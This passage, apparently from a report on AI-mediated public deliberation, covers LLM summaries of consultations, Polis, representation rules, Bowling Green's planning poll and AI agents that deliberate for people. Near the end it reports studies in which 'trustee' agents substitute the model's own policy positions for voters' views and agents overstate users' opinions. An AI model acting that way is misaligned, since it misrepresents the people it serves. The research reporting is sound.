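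The models distinguished supporters from opponents well, with 93% to 96% of their labels matching a human's. They differed much more on what the comments were about. Even after the researchers merged labels with similar meanings, all four models gave a comment the same main theme in only 1.4% of cases. With a list of 17 themes written by experts, the figure rose to 29.9%, and the models' themes matched the human labels 41% to 70% of the time.

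A convenience store worker objected that a rule on minimum stock would make fresh food spoil. One model labelled the comment "inventory waste", another "small store burden", and two "small business impact". All three labels are fair, but an official who reads about waste might allow smaller quantities, while one who reads about small businesses might exempt them from the rule. Changing the model affected the themes more than changing the wording of the instructions did, so whoever chooses the model has some influence over which arguments officials see.

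Each reading has some basis in the comment, so a more capable model might not end the disagreement. Najera and colleagues recommend keeping all the labels and having a person read the comments on which the models disagree.

### Merging by stages

Tessler and colleagues suggest merging statements step by step, which would avoid one enormous summary. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the Habermas Machine writes a group statement for each table. It then merges these statements ten at a time into ten cluster statements, and finally merges those into one. Each merge involves only ten texts, close to the number the machine has worked with, and residents can inspect the statements at every stage to see where something changed.

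The weakness of this design is that small minorities can disappear at the first stage. Suppose 2% of the residents, 20 people, hold a view, and the organisers assign seats at random. A table of 10 then has an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of 10) of including none of them, a 17% chance of including exactly one, and about a 1.6% chance of including two or more.

A statement that all ten members are meant to endorse has little room for a point that only one of them makes. If a table reports a view only when at least two members hold it, about 1.6 of the 100 tables will report this one. Suppose the later stages work in the same way, so that a cluster includes a view only if two of its tables report it, and the final statement only if two clusters do. Small differences in support then become very large ones:

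| Share of residents who hold the view | Tables that report it, out of 100 | Clusters that report it, out of 10 | Chance that it reaches the final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8.6 | 2.1 | 66% |
| 10% | 26 | 7.9 | almost 100% |

A person who read all 1,000 opinions would come across the 2% view 20 times. After merging by stages, it has one chance in 200 of appearing at all. (Voting methods that guarantee large minorities a statement of their own would not protect a group this small unless the list of statements were long.)

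The result depends heavily on the rule of two, which is an assumption. If tables reported every view that even one member held, about 18 tables would report this one. Organisers could also seat the 20 people together at two full tables, which would both report the view, but those people would then spend the discussion agreeing with each other. Mixing the tables improves deliberation but makes small minorities' views less likely to be reported.

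A better solution is for each table to send up a list of the points raised and how many members made each one. The final stage could then add up the tallies and find that 20 people in 1,000 shared this view. The tables would still need to describe the same point in similar words, which Najera and colleagues' results suggest is difficult.

Merging by stages works better when the first stage summarises one contribution at a time. Cunningham and colleagues also had the models summarise each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, the proposals and a few quotations. The models then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from these. This greatly reduced the bias against speakers in the middle. It did little to reduce the bias against speakers of other languages, probably because some meaning is lost when a model first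 reads or translates their speeches.

### Deciding what to include before writing

A model that summarises in one pass selects what to include as it writes. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separated these steps when summarising film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. One model recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of a film, such as the plot and the pacing. A formula, with no language model involved, then calculated the overall description that had the least total disagreement with the critics. Finally, a language model turned that description into prose.

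This helped weak models a lot. Another model scored the summaries out of ten for how well they covered the critics' opinions, and a small Llama model scored 1.5 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.9 with the formula. GPT-5 scored about 7 with either method, but its summaries showed the critics' disagreements less clearly with the formula. So the technique may matter most to organisers who want to run a small model on their own computers, for privacy or to avoid depending on a company. Film reviews are also an easy case, because the topics critics discuss are known in advance. In a public consultation, the most valuable contribution may be about a topic that is not on the list.

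*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes using software to classify all the opinions, then giving the language model only a small subset with the same spread of views. The resulting summaries overemphasised the majority less than ordinary ones. Since summaries in DeliberationBank stopped improving at around 100 opinions, using a subset may barely reduce their quality on average. But a matching subset of 100 would include only two opinions expressing a view held by 2% of people, and usually none expressing a view held by one person in 1,000.

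### Checking a summary of 10,000 opinions

A summary can include invented claims or omit points that contributors made. Readers can catch an invented claim by looking for its source, but they can't notice an omission unless they know what was in the contributions, and reading 10,000 opinions takes one person about 45 hours.

A checker who reads only a sample of the contributions can easily miss an important omission from the summary. Suppose ten of the 10,000 people describe a serious flaw in a proposal and the summary leaves it out. A checker who reads 300 opinions at random has only a 26% chance of seeing any of the ten, and would have to read about 2,600 for a 95% chance. A sample is enough to confirm that a summary has the main views right, but models already do that well.

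People checking the results also have no agreed answer to compare them with. On the water review, Consult matched human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams doing the same sorting matched each other 55% of the time. In a government evaluation, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, about 700 each. Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that Consult sorts responses into a given list of themes about as well as people do, but weaker evidence that the list is the right one. Few organisers can afford 125 reviewers for a check like this.

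Tessler and colleagues compare the difficulty to a problem in AI safety called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise work too large or complex to check directly. One answer is to split the work into stages, and another is to have a model criticise the summary. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model wrote criticisms. It would make sense to use a different company's model as the critic, because one that shares the summariser's blind spots will miss the same omissions.

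People can also use the disagreements between models that Najera and colleagues observed to choose which comments to read, but this saves less reading than organisers might hope. Even with the experts' list, the models disagreed about support or split three or four ways on the theme for 266 of the 1,260 comments (21%). At that rate, people would need to read about 2,100 of every 10,000 contributions.

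Links to sources make summaries quicker to check. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) argues that every theme or summary a model writes should link to the quotations behind it. If a model puts several different experiences of disability under one label, for example, people can read the quotations and decide whether the experiences belong together.

Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a system that identifies the topics in 4,322 responses to a European Union consultation on consumer protection online. For each topic it found in a response, the model had to quote the words that supported that topic. The researchers searched the original texts for all 20,951 quotations and found 99.1% of them. The model may have made up or altered the other nearly 200. Readers can go from a topic to the quotations, and from there to the full response.

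The model could also add topics the Commission had not listed, and it found concerns about age verification and about payment companies refusing to handle legal products. It produced 1,458 new labels, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers reduced to 224 using software and some manual review. This step could have removed uncommon concerns, so the public website shows both sets of labels. The links prove that somebody said what the system reports, but readers can find points the model never extracted only by reading the original responses.

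Participants can help find those omissions, because each of them knows one of the 10,000 opinions. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, by Jigsaw, a Google company, describes its project with the Napolitan Institute, in which more than 2,500 Americans answered questions in their own words. Over 90% of them felt the AI's summary represented their opinions. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) describes the project's public report, which lets readers explore all the opinions and quotations. People reviewed the AI's topics for the report.

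This kind of check takes each person a few minutes and covers every view whose holder responds. But the 90% figure is an average, and the other 10% could be as many as 250 people. If they mostly share a few uncommon views, the summary has failed to represent the kind of views that summaries tend to miss. Organisers should therefore publish the figure separately for each opinion group. Feeling represented is also a weak test, since a vague summary can satisfy nearly everyone. A stricter test would ask participants to point to the sentence that contains their main reason, and send any missing reasons to a person who can revise the text.

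## Statements chosen to represent a large public

Organisers can publish a short list of statements, chosen so that as many people as possible find one that represents their view. A single summary of the whole public would instead require a person or model to decide how much space each view gets. A list also does not require a divided public to agree on one text, so it avoids Palomo Hernández's main complaint about the Habermas Machine. People can vote on each statement, which lets organisers count how many people it represents.

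The difficulty then becomes choosing the list. There may be thousands of statements for five places, and different selection rules favour different people.

### How Polis finds agreement

Organisers most often use Polis for this, an open-source program that a non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project, maintains. It predates today's language models, and its core is ordinary statistics. A consultation goes through these steps:

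1. The organiser asks a question and usually supplies a few statements to start with.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
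4. It reduces each row to two numbers, which serve as that participant's position on a map. People who voted alike end up close together.
5. It looks for two to five clusters of people on the map.
6. It ranks the statements by how much support they have in every cluster.

The fourth step uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of statements on which people's votes vary most. In a consultation about housing, a person's horizontal position on the map might mostly reflect their votes on new apartment blocks, and their vertical position their votes on rent control. The clusters come from these votes, so nobody has to say which party they support.

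To rank a statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each cluster is to agree with it. If A members of the cluster agreed, out of N who voted or passed on the statement, the estimate is:

p = (A + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a few early votes from counting too much. After a single vote in favour, p is 2/3 and not 100%. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the clusters:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

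where k is the number of clusters. Suppose that 100 people form a cluster of 60 and a cluster of 40, and all of them vote on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in the cluster of 60 | Agree in the cluster of 40 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the main road | 54 | 8 | 62 | 0.19 |
| Repair the pavements | 36 | 26 | 62 | 0.38 |

The two statements are equally popular, but the one about repairing the pavements scores twice as high because both clusters tend to support it. This is a bridging rule, which favors statements approved by people who usually disagree.

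Every cluster has the same influence on the score, whatever its size. If the clusters had 95 and 5 members, the five could sink a statement that nearly everyone else wanted. So the rule gives members of small clusters more say than a majority vote would, though only to block a statement. It does not promise them a statement of their own. (Polis does also display the statements that set each cluster apart, which shows readers what the groups disagree about.)

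People do not all see the same statements either. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis ranks statements and is more likely to show those near the top. Participants therefore spend less time on hopeless proposals, but a good statement with an unlucky start gets fewer chances to recover.

### Justified representation

Bridging works when the clusters agree on something. When they don't, organisers need a rule that divides the places on the list fairly among people who disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has such rules because electing a legislature or committee poses the same problem. Statements correspond to candidates, and agreeing with a statement to approving a candidate.

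The basic requirement is justified representation. With n people and k places on the list, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one place. A list satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves a statement on the list.

With 100 people and five places, n/k is 20. Suppose the public consists of blocs of 60, 25 and 15 people, and each person approves all of their own bloc's statements and no others. If the bloc of 60 has submitted at least five statements, choosing the five most popular gives it every place, since each of its statements has 60 approvals. This breaks the requirement, because the bloc of 25 is larger than 20 and agrees on what it wants, but gets nothing. Leaving out the bloc of 15 doesn't break the requirement, because 15 is less than 20.

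To satisfy justified representation, organisers can pick the statement with the most approvals, set aside everyone who approves it, and then pick the most approved statement among the people who remain. In the example, the first pick satisfies the bloc of 60 and the second satisfies the bloc of 25. The remaining 15 people are fewer than the 20 needed to require another statement, so the organisers can fill the other three places however they like.

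The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If exactly 20 people share a view and one of them approves another statement on the list, the list may include nothing that the other 19 approve. The list can also misrepresent the size of each bloc, since one statement for the bloc of 60, one for the bloc of 25 and three for the bloc of 15 would satisfy the guarantee.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter version, balanced justified representation, in *Generative Social Choice*. Each person is matched to one statement on the list, with the same number of people per statement, here 20. The list passes if some matching leaves no group of 20 or more people who all don't approve the statements they are matched to but would all approve the same alternative. The bloc of 60 must therefore get at least three statements, because two would cover only 40 of them and leave 20 matched to statements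 they don't approve.

| Rule | Bloc of 60 | Bloc of 25 | Bloc of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most popular | 5 places | none | none |
| Justified representation | at least 1 | at least 1 | no guarantee |
| Balanced version | at least 3 | at least 1 | no guarantee |

Balance matters because readers take the list to represent the public. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia illustrate this in a sequel, also titled *Generative Social Choice* (2025), with a list of one opinion and its opposite. Everyone agrees with one of the statements, but the two take up equal space even if far more people hold one opinion than the other. The sequel's method lets statements differ in length and matches each opinion's share of the text to the share of people who hold it.

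Neither version protects very small groups. A view that 2% of people hold would be guaranteed a place only on a list of 50 or more statements. But an organiser can state this limit in advance, which nobody can do for a summary that a model writes in one pass.

### Lists that a language model writes

Polis can list only statements that participants have submitted. Two groups might both accept a position that nobody thought to write down, and a language model could write it. But the model might also favour some people, and nobody can prove how a language model will behave.

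Fish and colleagues get around this in two steps. They first prove what the process would guarantee if the model answered perfectly, then measure how close a real model comes to perfect answers. The process uses only two kinds of request, which they call queries.

A discriminative query asks a model to predict how highly a person would rate a given statement, based on what that person has written. A generative query gives the model a group of people and a number r, and asks for a new statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is 1, the model could please one person and ignore the others, while if r is the size of the group, it would have to find a statement that nobody minded. When five statements are to be chosen for 100 people, r is 20.

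The process starts by generating the best statement for 20 of the 100 people. It predicts everyone's rating of that statement, assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and removes them from the pool. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, and so on until it has five statements.

Perfect answers from the model would guarantee balanced representation. Suppose that 20 people would all have rated some other statement, X, at 5 or more, but all rate the statements they were matched to below 5. Just before the first of them left the pool, all 20 were still there, so the model could have offered X. Whatever it offered instead must therefore have had at least 20 people rating it 5 or more. The person who left was among that statement's 20 strongest supporters, so they must have rated it at least 5, which contradicts the assumption. The argument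 covers every possible statement, including those that no participant wrote.

A real model's mistakes can leave someone unrepresented. If the model overestimates how much a person likes the first statement, the process counts that person as satisfied and writes the later statements for other people. Fish and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by hiding one of each participant's ratings and having the model predict it. On a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions were off by 0.93 on average, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These averages are good, but the model could still misread people with unusual views much more often than others, which Fish and colleagues say needs more study.

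GPT-4o was worse at generative queries. It could write a statement for people who broadly agreed, but it could not identify which people in a large set might agree. The researchers therefore used separate software to group participants with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

The August 2024 pilot was about abortion. The researchers recruited 100 Americans who matched the country on gender and on voting in 2020. Participants answered four open questions, such as whether there were situations in which they felt unsure, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements. Half of them took more than 26 minutes, while the Habermas Machine's participants had five minutes to give an opinion.

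The process generated five statements from these answers. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers at once and asked it for five statements. A new sample of 100 Americans then rated all ten without knowing which method had produced each one. For each list, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest ratings overall.

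| Result among the 100 new participants | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Matched statement captures their view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that a statement on the other list would serve better | 5 | 9 |

The last row tests the guarantee. A group of 20 would have broken it, and neither list had a group close to that size. The five people the process served worst would have given the highest rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases.

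Of 100 people, 84 felt excellently or exceptionally represented, which is impressive on such a divisive subject, especially because they had not written any of the material. But this measure is favourable because the researchers chose the matching that suited people best. The single prompt did nearly as well, and with 100 raters the difference may be due to chance. The main advantage of the full process is the reasoning behind it, which would matter more on an issue where a single prompt went wrong.

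Fish and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the machine's list, and the organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a group of 20 or more people whom the list had failed to represent. Such omissions would be easy to catch, unlike those in an ordinary summary, provided that someone in the group had put its view into a statement.

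The process might also work for a whole country. Everybody's answers would be too much for a model to draft from at once, and Fish and colleagues prove that in the worst case there is no efficient way around this. If the model can read the answers of only an eighth of the participants at a time, guaranteeing that five statements represent 6,000 people could take about 10⁴³ generative queries. The worst case requires a very unusual public, in which almost any set of people has a statement that only they like.

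Real opinions have more structure, since people who agree on one thing tend to agree on others. Fish and colleagues measure this structure with a number d, the size of the largest set of people such that every possible subset has a statement that appeals to its members and to nobody else in the set. If opinions differ along three dimensions, such as economic, social and religious views, d is 4. The model can then draft from a random sample whose required size grows in proportion to

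k⁴ × (d + log(k ÷ δ))

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. The model still has to predict each participant's rating of each statement, but it can do that one person at a time. The sample is not small, however. With five places, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression comes to about 12,000, and the theorem multiplies this by a constant it does not specify. A list of ten would need nearly 17 times as many people.

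### Comparing the rules on real votes

The bloc example is exaggerated, because real people usually approve some of the other side's statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several selection rules using Americans' votes on statements about the right to protest. The votes came from Remesh, a commercial platform where people write an opinion and vote on a few others, and a model fills in their remaining votes. The researchers concentrated on two questions for which more than a fifth of participants approved none of five randomly chosen statements.

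They tried choosing statements by popularity, by a bridging rule, by a rule that maximises variety, and by both versions of justified representation. Unlike Polis's bridging rule, theirs ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any political group, so it requires knowing people's politics. They also designed a rule that adds variety to balanced representation by avoiding near-duplicates.

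Picking the most popular statements left about as many people unrepresented as picking at random, and sometimes more. Popular statements tend to resemble one another, so each additional one represents few new people. Bridging did better, and the rules based on justified representation did best on short lists. The new rule was strongest with two or three statements. On somewhat longer lists, maximising variety could beat both established representation rules, though it offers no guarantees. No rule was best on every measure, and bridging was best at finding a statement that all political groups could accept.

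These patterns held up on a second, complete set of votes from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. Hafid and colleagues did not test whether participants in a live consultation would notice the difference. The results still suggest that publishing a "top five" by popularity is a poor choice, and that the rule should be chosen openly before the votes come in. A web demonstration using a Polis poll from Kentucky, *Together, we'll build the BG of 2050*, lets readers switch between rules and see different people's comments appear.

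### Bowling Green, Kentucky

That poll was part of a planning effort in Warren County, which surrounds the city of Bowling Green. The county has about 150,000 residents, and the local chamber of commerce expects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the Republican who heads the county government, wanted a plan for this growth and had little faith in the usual meetings. He told Woodruff and Carlson, in the PBS report *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, that "23 people show up" at a town hall and 20 of them are unhappy.

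The city had already tried Polis in 2018, when about 2,000 of its 65,000 residents used it to find local issues they agreed on, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. In 2025 the county worked with the Project, a local strategy firm called Innovation Engine, and Jigsaw, the Google company behind the national opinion project with the Napolitan Institute. They asked on their website what people wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

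Between 14 February and 17 March, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that they voted on 3,940 ideas. Even if all the participants were residents, they would be about 5% of the county, a small share, but more than three times the share that joined France's Great National Debate.

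On average, each person voted on 131 ideas and each idea received 263 votes, so about 97% of possible votes were never cast. If the software had shown ideas at random, two typical participants would have voted on only about four of the same ideas. Polis shows some ideas more than others, which increases the overlap, but a map of opinion drawn from so few shared votes is still rough. The missing votes are less of a problem for estimating how many people liked an idea.

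Moderators also decided which ideas the public could vote on. In the last week, Horowitz reported in the local newspaper (*BG 2050*, 2025) that people had submitted about 5,500 statements and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderators removed the rest, mainly for redundancy. Removing duplicates saves voters time, but somebody has to judge whether two statements make the same point.

Nobody knows who was missing. The organisers collected no demographic data, so they could not compare the participants with the county or adjust the results. Darshana Narayanan, who managed the project on the ground, told Horowitz that the groups often underrepresented in such discussions included rural residents, immigrants and people of varied economic backgrounds, and that organisers were trying to reach them. The National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* credits the process with reaching communities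 of all backgrounds, but without data neither it nor anybody else can check this. (Anonymity also makes fake participants harder to detect.)

There is some evidence that the format drew in people who would not have come to a meeting. Laura Torres, a homeowner, told PBS that residents could take part before work or on a lunch break. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer who had given up on planning meetings, said the project got her involved again. These are a few people whom reporters chose to interview, so their accounts show only that the format can have this effect.

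The AI's part was modest. Jigsaw's tool, Sensemaker, used Google's Gemini model to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and write short summaries. It found 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities, for example, and 209 about roads and traffic. Residents' votes, not the model, determined how popular each idea was. The report marks each AI-written summary with an asterisk and advises readers to verify its conclusions before using them in decisions. It also makes all the ideas public.

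Woodruff and Carlson report that more than half the proposals had 80% agreement. In the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman said that redeveloping the riverfront was one of them. Gorman thought it helped that people did not know whether an idea came from a neighbour they disliked. That may be true, but many of the proposals were also easy to like. People could vote for more parks, better schools and less traffic without considering the cost, or choosing between new houses and the farmland they would replace. Support for cycle paths and trails was more mixed when a statement mentioned large tax increases.

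The results then went to around 100 volunteers, who met monthly in eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health. The planning effort had begun in 2023 with a workshop of about 40 local leaders. The volunteers read the public's ideas, combined them with their own and wrote recommendations. Innovation Engine condensed these into nine priorities with advice from a steering committee, and the priorities were presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026 in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026).

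Some of the public's wishes are easy to recognise in the nine priorities, one of which includes developing the riverfront, more connected venues for live performances and an indoor sports complex. Others are harder to trace. The public report highlights a request to ease traffic on Scottsville Road, but the summary of the nine priorities doesn't mention congestion. The top priority, a shared story and brand for the region, may well have a basis in the 237 ideas about community pride and image. But the summary gives no vote counts, so a resident cannot tell how much the public's votes decided the order and how much the volunteers did.

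Taiwan has used Polis for longer and in a different way. Its vTaiwan process, which Weinberg calls pioneering in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), took up the regulation of Uber in 2015. Participants were split between those who favoured Uber and those who favoured taxis, but both sides wanted safeguards such as passenger insurance. Officials then discussed the points of agreement with Uber and the taxi trade in a meeting the public could watch online, and the government drew on those points in its new rules. In a speech transcribed on SayIt, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said the United States had tried some of this "on a smaller scale" in Bowling Green.

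Taiwan's consultation asked a narrow question that a ministry had to answer, and the people with the most at stake argued about the results in public. Bowling Green's asked about many issues and passed the answers to volunteers. It is much easier to see whether a government has acted on a proposal to require insurance than on a wish for a thriving downtown.

### Voting without discussion

Enríquez and colleagues include Polis among the platforms that put deliberative principles into practice. It limits how much one person can dominate and focuses attention on ideas instead of identities. It has no reply button, which prevents personal attacks. Polis also satisfies one of Fishkin and Luskin's conditions unusually well, because people who don't know who made a statement can hardly judge it by its source.

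But Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish deliberation from merely adding up preferences. Voting on statements involves some reflection, since a participant who sees 131 of them will come across ideas that are new to them and may think about a few. At ten seconds a vote, though, voting on all of them takes about 22 minutes, and a short statement has little room for a reason.

Participants give hardly any reasons for their views. Someone who disagrees with a statement can submit their own, but the person they are answering may never see it. In Bowling Green the organisers accepted no new statements in the final week, so anyone who first visited then could only vote. The project recorded votes but did not ask the same questions before and after, so nobody can say whether participants changed their minds.

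AI-mediated deliberation cannot be deep, equal and large at the same time if participants only vote. McKinney and Chwalisz rightly call this a way of mapping opinion. Weinberg is more hopeful, writing that AI-assisted synthesis lets tens of thousands of people take part while "retaining the structure of small-group deliberation". That requires organisers to set up small groups, and Polis has none.

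Bowling Green did have small groups, but they were made up of about 100 volunteers, many of them local leaders, rather than the people who had voted. Thousands of people took part without discussing anything, and the few who held discussions were invited or volunteered. This is Fishkin's trilemma again, spread over two stages. Choosing the second group by lot would have made it a mini-public, with a map of public opinion among its briefing materials. The discussion would have been more equal, but nearly all the voters would still have been left out of it.

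Another way is to bring the voters back. *Visualizing "We the People"* describes a step in this direction by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute. Participants first wrote at length about what freedom and equality meant to them, then explored and responded to a map of everyone's answers, and finally rated consensus statements that the AI had written. Participants do more than agree or disagree, but they respond to a collection of opinions rather than to a person who can answer.

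Existing technology was enough to put Bowling Green's voters into discussions. In groups of ten, the 7,890 participants would have filled 789 rooms, fewer than the 890 that the Stanford platform's automated moderator ran for its event on the metaverse. Each group could have discussed a short, representative list of statements, with estimates of what each proposal would cost, and then voted on the same list again. Many participants would not have come, since an hour with strangers is a bigger commitment than 22 minutes on a phone. The votes of those who did would have shown the county which of its 80% majorities held after people discussed the costs.

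## AI representatives that deliberate on a person's behalf

Many of Bowling Green's voters would probably have skipped an hour-long discussion, no matter how good the moderator was. The Habermas Machine also requires about 15 minutes of each person's attention per question, and even a perfect mediator could not do their reading and writing for them.

Elections deal with people's limited attention by having one representative follow the issues for thousands, but those thousands disagree with one another. Some researchers therefore propose giving each person their own representative in the form of an AI agent, a language model that can take a series of actions, such as reading and posting, without a person prompting each one. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to proposals from 2005 onwards. In 2019 César Hidalgo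 suggested pairing each citizen with a digital twin to take part on their behalf. Nobody could test the idea properly until language models could hold a conversation.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate for their users. A user first chats with an agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it learns about the user's values in a text file called its memory. The user also sets how often the agent should look for new discussions. Each time, the agent goes through these steps:

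1. It looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that its memory covers the user's views.
2. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory.
3. It reads everyone's opinions and may propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit the user's values.

The Schulze method then picks a winner. There are no rounds and no deadline. When an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the result. The other agents can move it up or down later.

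Users can edit the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statement their agent wrote. They can also send the agent to a particular deliberation after it interviews them about the topic. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them.

According to *Habermolt*, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations by May 2026. At 15 minutes per deliberation, a person would need 35 hours to take part in all 140.

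Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Those who made corrections often toned down a claim, for instance by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The original claims may have been too strong because the agents' instructions forbid hedging and presenting both sides. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future opinions, so a user whose agent has repeated a mistake in 20 deliberations must find and fix all 20.

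The developers also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two language models, acting as judges, rated Habermolt's statements the most representative of the agents' views, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single prompt that asked for a specific proposal scored 3.9 and 2.9 on that scale, but represented the agents less well. This is some evidence that aiming for endorsement produces bland texts, but no users judged the statements.

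### How well an agent can know a person

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by its effect on the group. An agent doesn't have to use the person's words, as long as the group reaches a result that its members value as much as the one they would have reached with the person there.

They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine. They trained models on critiques that participants had written, then replaced one member's critique, or everyone's, with critiques from the models. The mediator then revised its statement as usual. With trained models, the members' predicted endorsement of the new statement fell little or not at all.

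However, the researchers noticed that the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques, so an agent could misrepresent a lone dissenter and still pass the test, because the result would not change. One person had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller of the two trained models wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger model included the warning. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for simulations that help to design decision procedures, and do not advocate using them in place of people.

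There is much less reason for optimism when an agent must answer questions on new subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the person and the model the same new questions. Across 19 studies and 164 measures, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.20.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only facts such as age, income and party, and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. So the 500 answers improved the match very little over demographic facts alone, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. Several newer models did no better overall, although all of them are old by the standards of late 2026.

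Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. Better-informed people already speak more in Deliberative Polls, so this uneven accuracy could add to an advantage that some groups have in person.

Habermolt's agents show a similar loss of individuality. The developers measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the software treats two texts as identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began "Technical safety governance is". A longer memory did not make opinions more distinctive. The gap suggests that an agent needs to ask its user about each topic, though the size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from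 topic interviews. These interviews would take up some of the attention that agents are supposed to save.

An agent that deliberates also has to respond to arguments its person has never heard. Other agents' arguments can't change its position if it only repeats the person's current view, but if it is allowed to change position, it must guess what would persuade the person or serve their interests.

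Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, show how that guess can go wrong. They had four language models vote on policies for 100 fictional Americans. As a delegate, each model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how each outcome would affect the voter's welfare, giving most weight to the long term, and chose the better one. On contested policies, Republican voters' delegates agreed with the model's own default position 19% of the time, and their trustees 62%. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

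Trustees also moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, and some people might want that. But a Republican whose agent changes its position on immigration might reasonably suspect that the model's views had replaced hers. Because the voters were fictional, nobody can say what real people would have concluded after thinking longer.

### When only agents deliberate

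Agents tend to agree quickly. Anthis and colleagues first had agents representing simulated people draft rules for AI systems that work in large groups. The agents agreed so fast that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round. To produce any lasting conflict, the researchers had to change the task and have the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared agents with people on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had discussed, using 1,980 runs of five agents each across 11 combinations of models. In two thirds of the runs the agents discussed the topic for two rounds, and in the rest they answered the survey twice without discussion. Before any discussion, the agents' answers were about a third as far apart as the human members' (6.5 against 18.8). People then moved closer together by 1.2, while the agents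 moved apart by 0.3 to 0.4.

By the usual standards the agents' discussions looked good, scoring 2.94 out of 4 for quality against 2.98 in a human Deliberative Poll. Flechtner therefore added a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether members who weigh the considerations alike also rank the policies alike. For each pair of members, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their policy rankings, and finds the gap between the two. Then:

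index = 1 − 2 × average gap

If two members' considerations correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings at 0.6, the gap is 0.2, and a group with that average gap scores 0.6 on the index. A group can score highly even if its members disagree about the policy. The index rose by 0.10 in the human assemblies but by only 0.03 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and it fell on some ethically contested topics.

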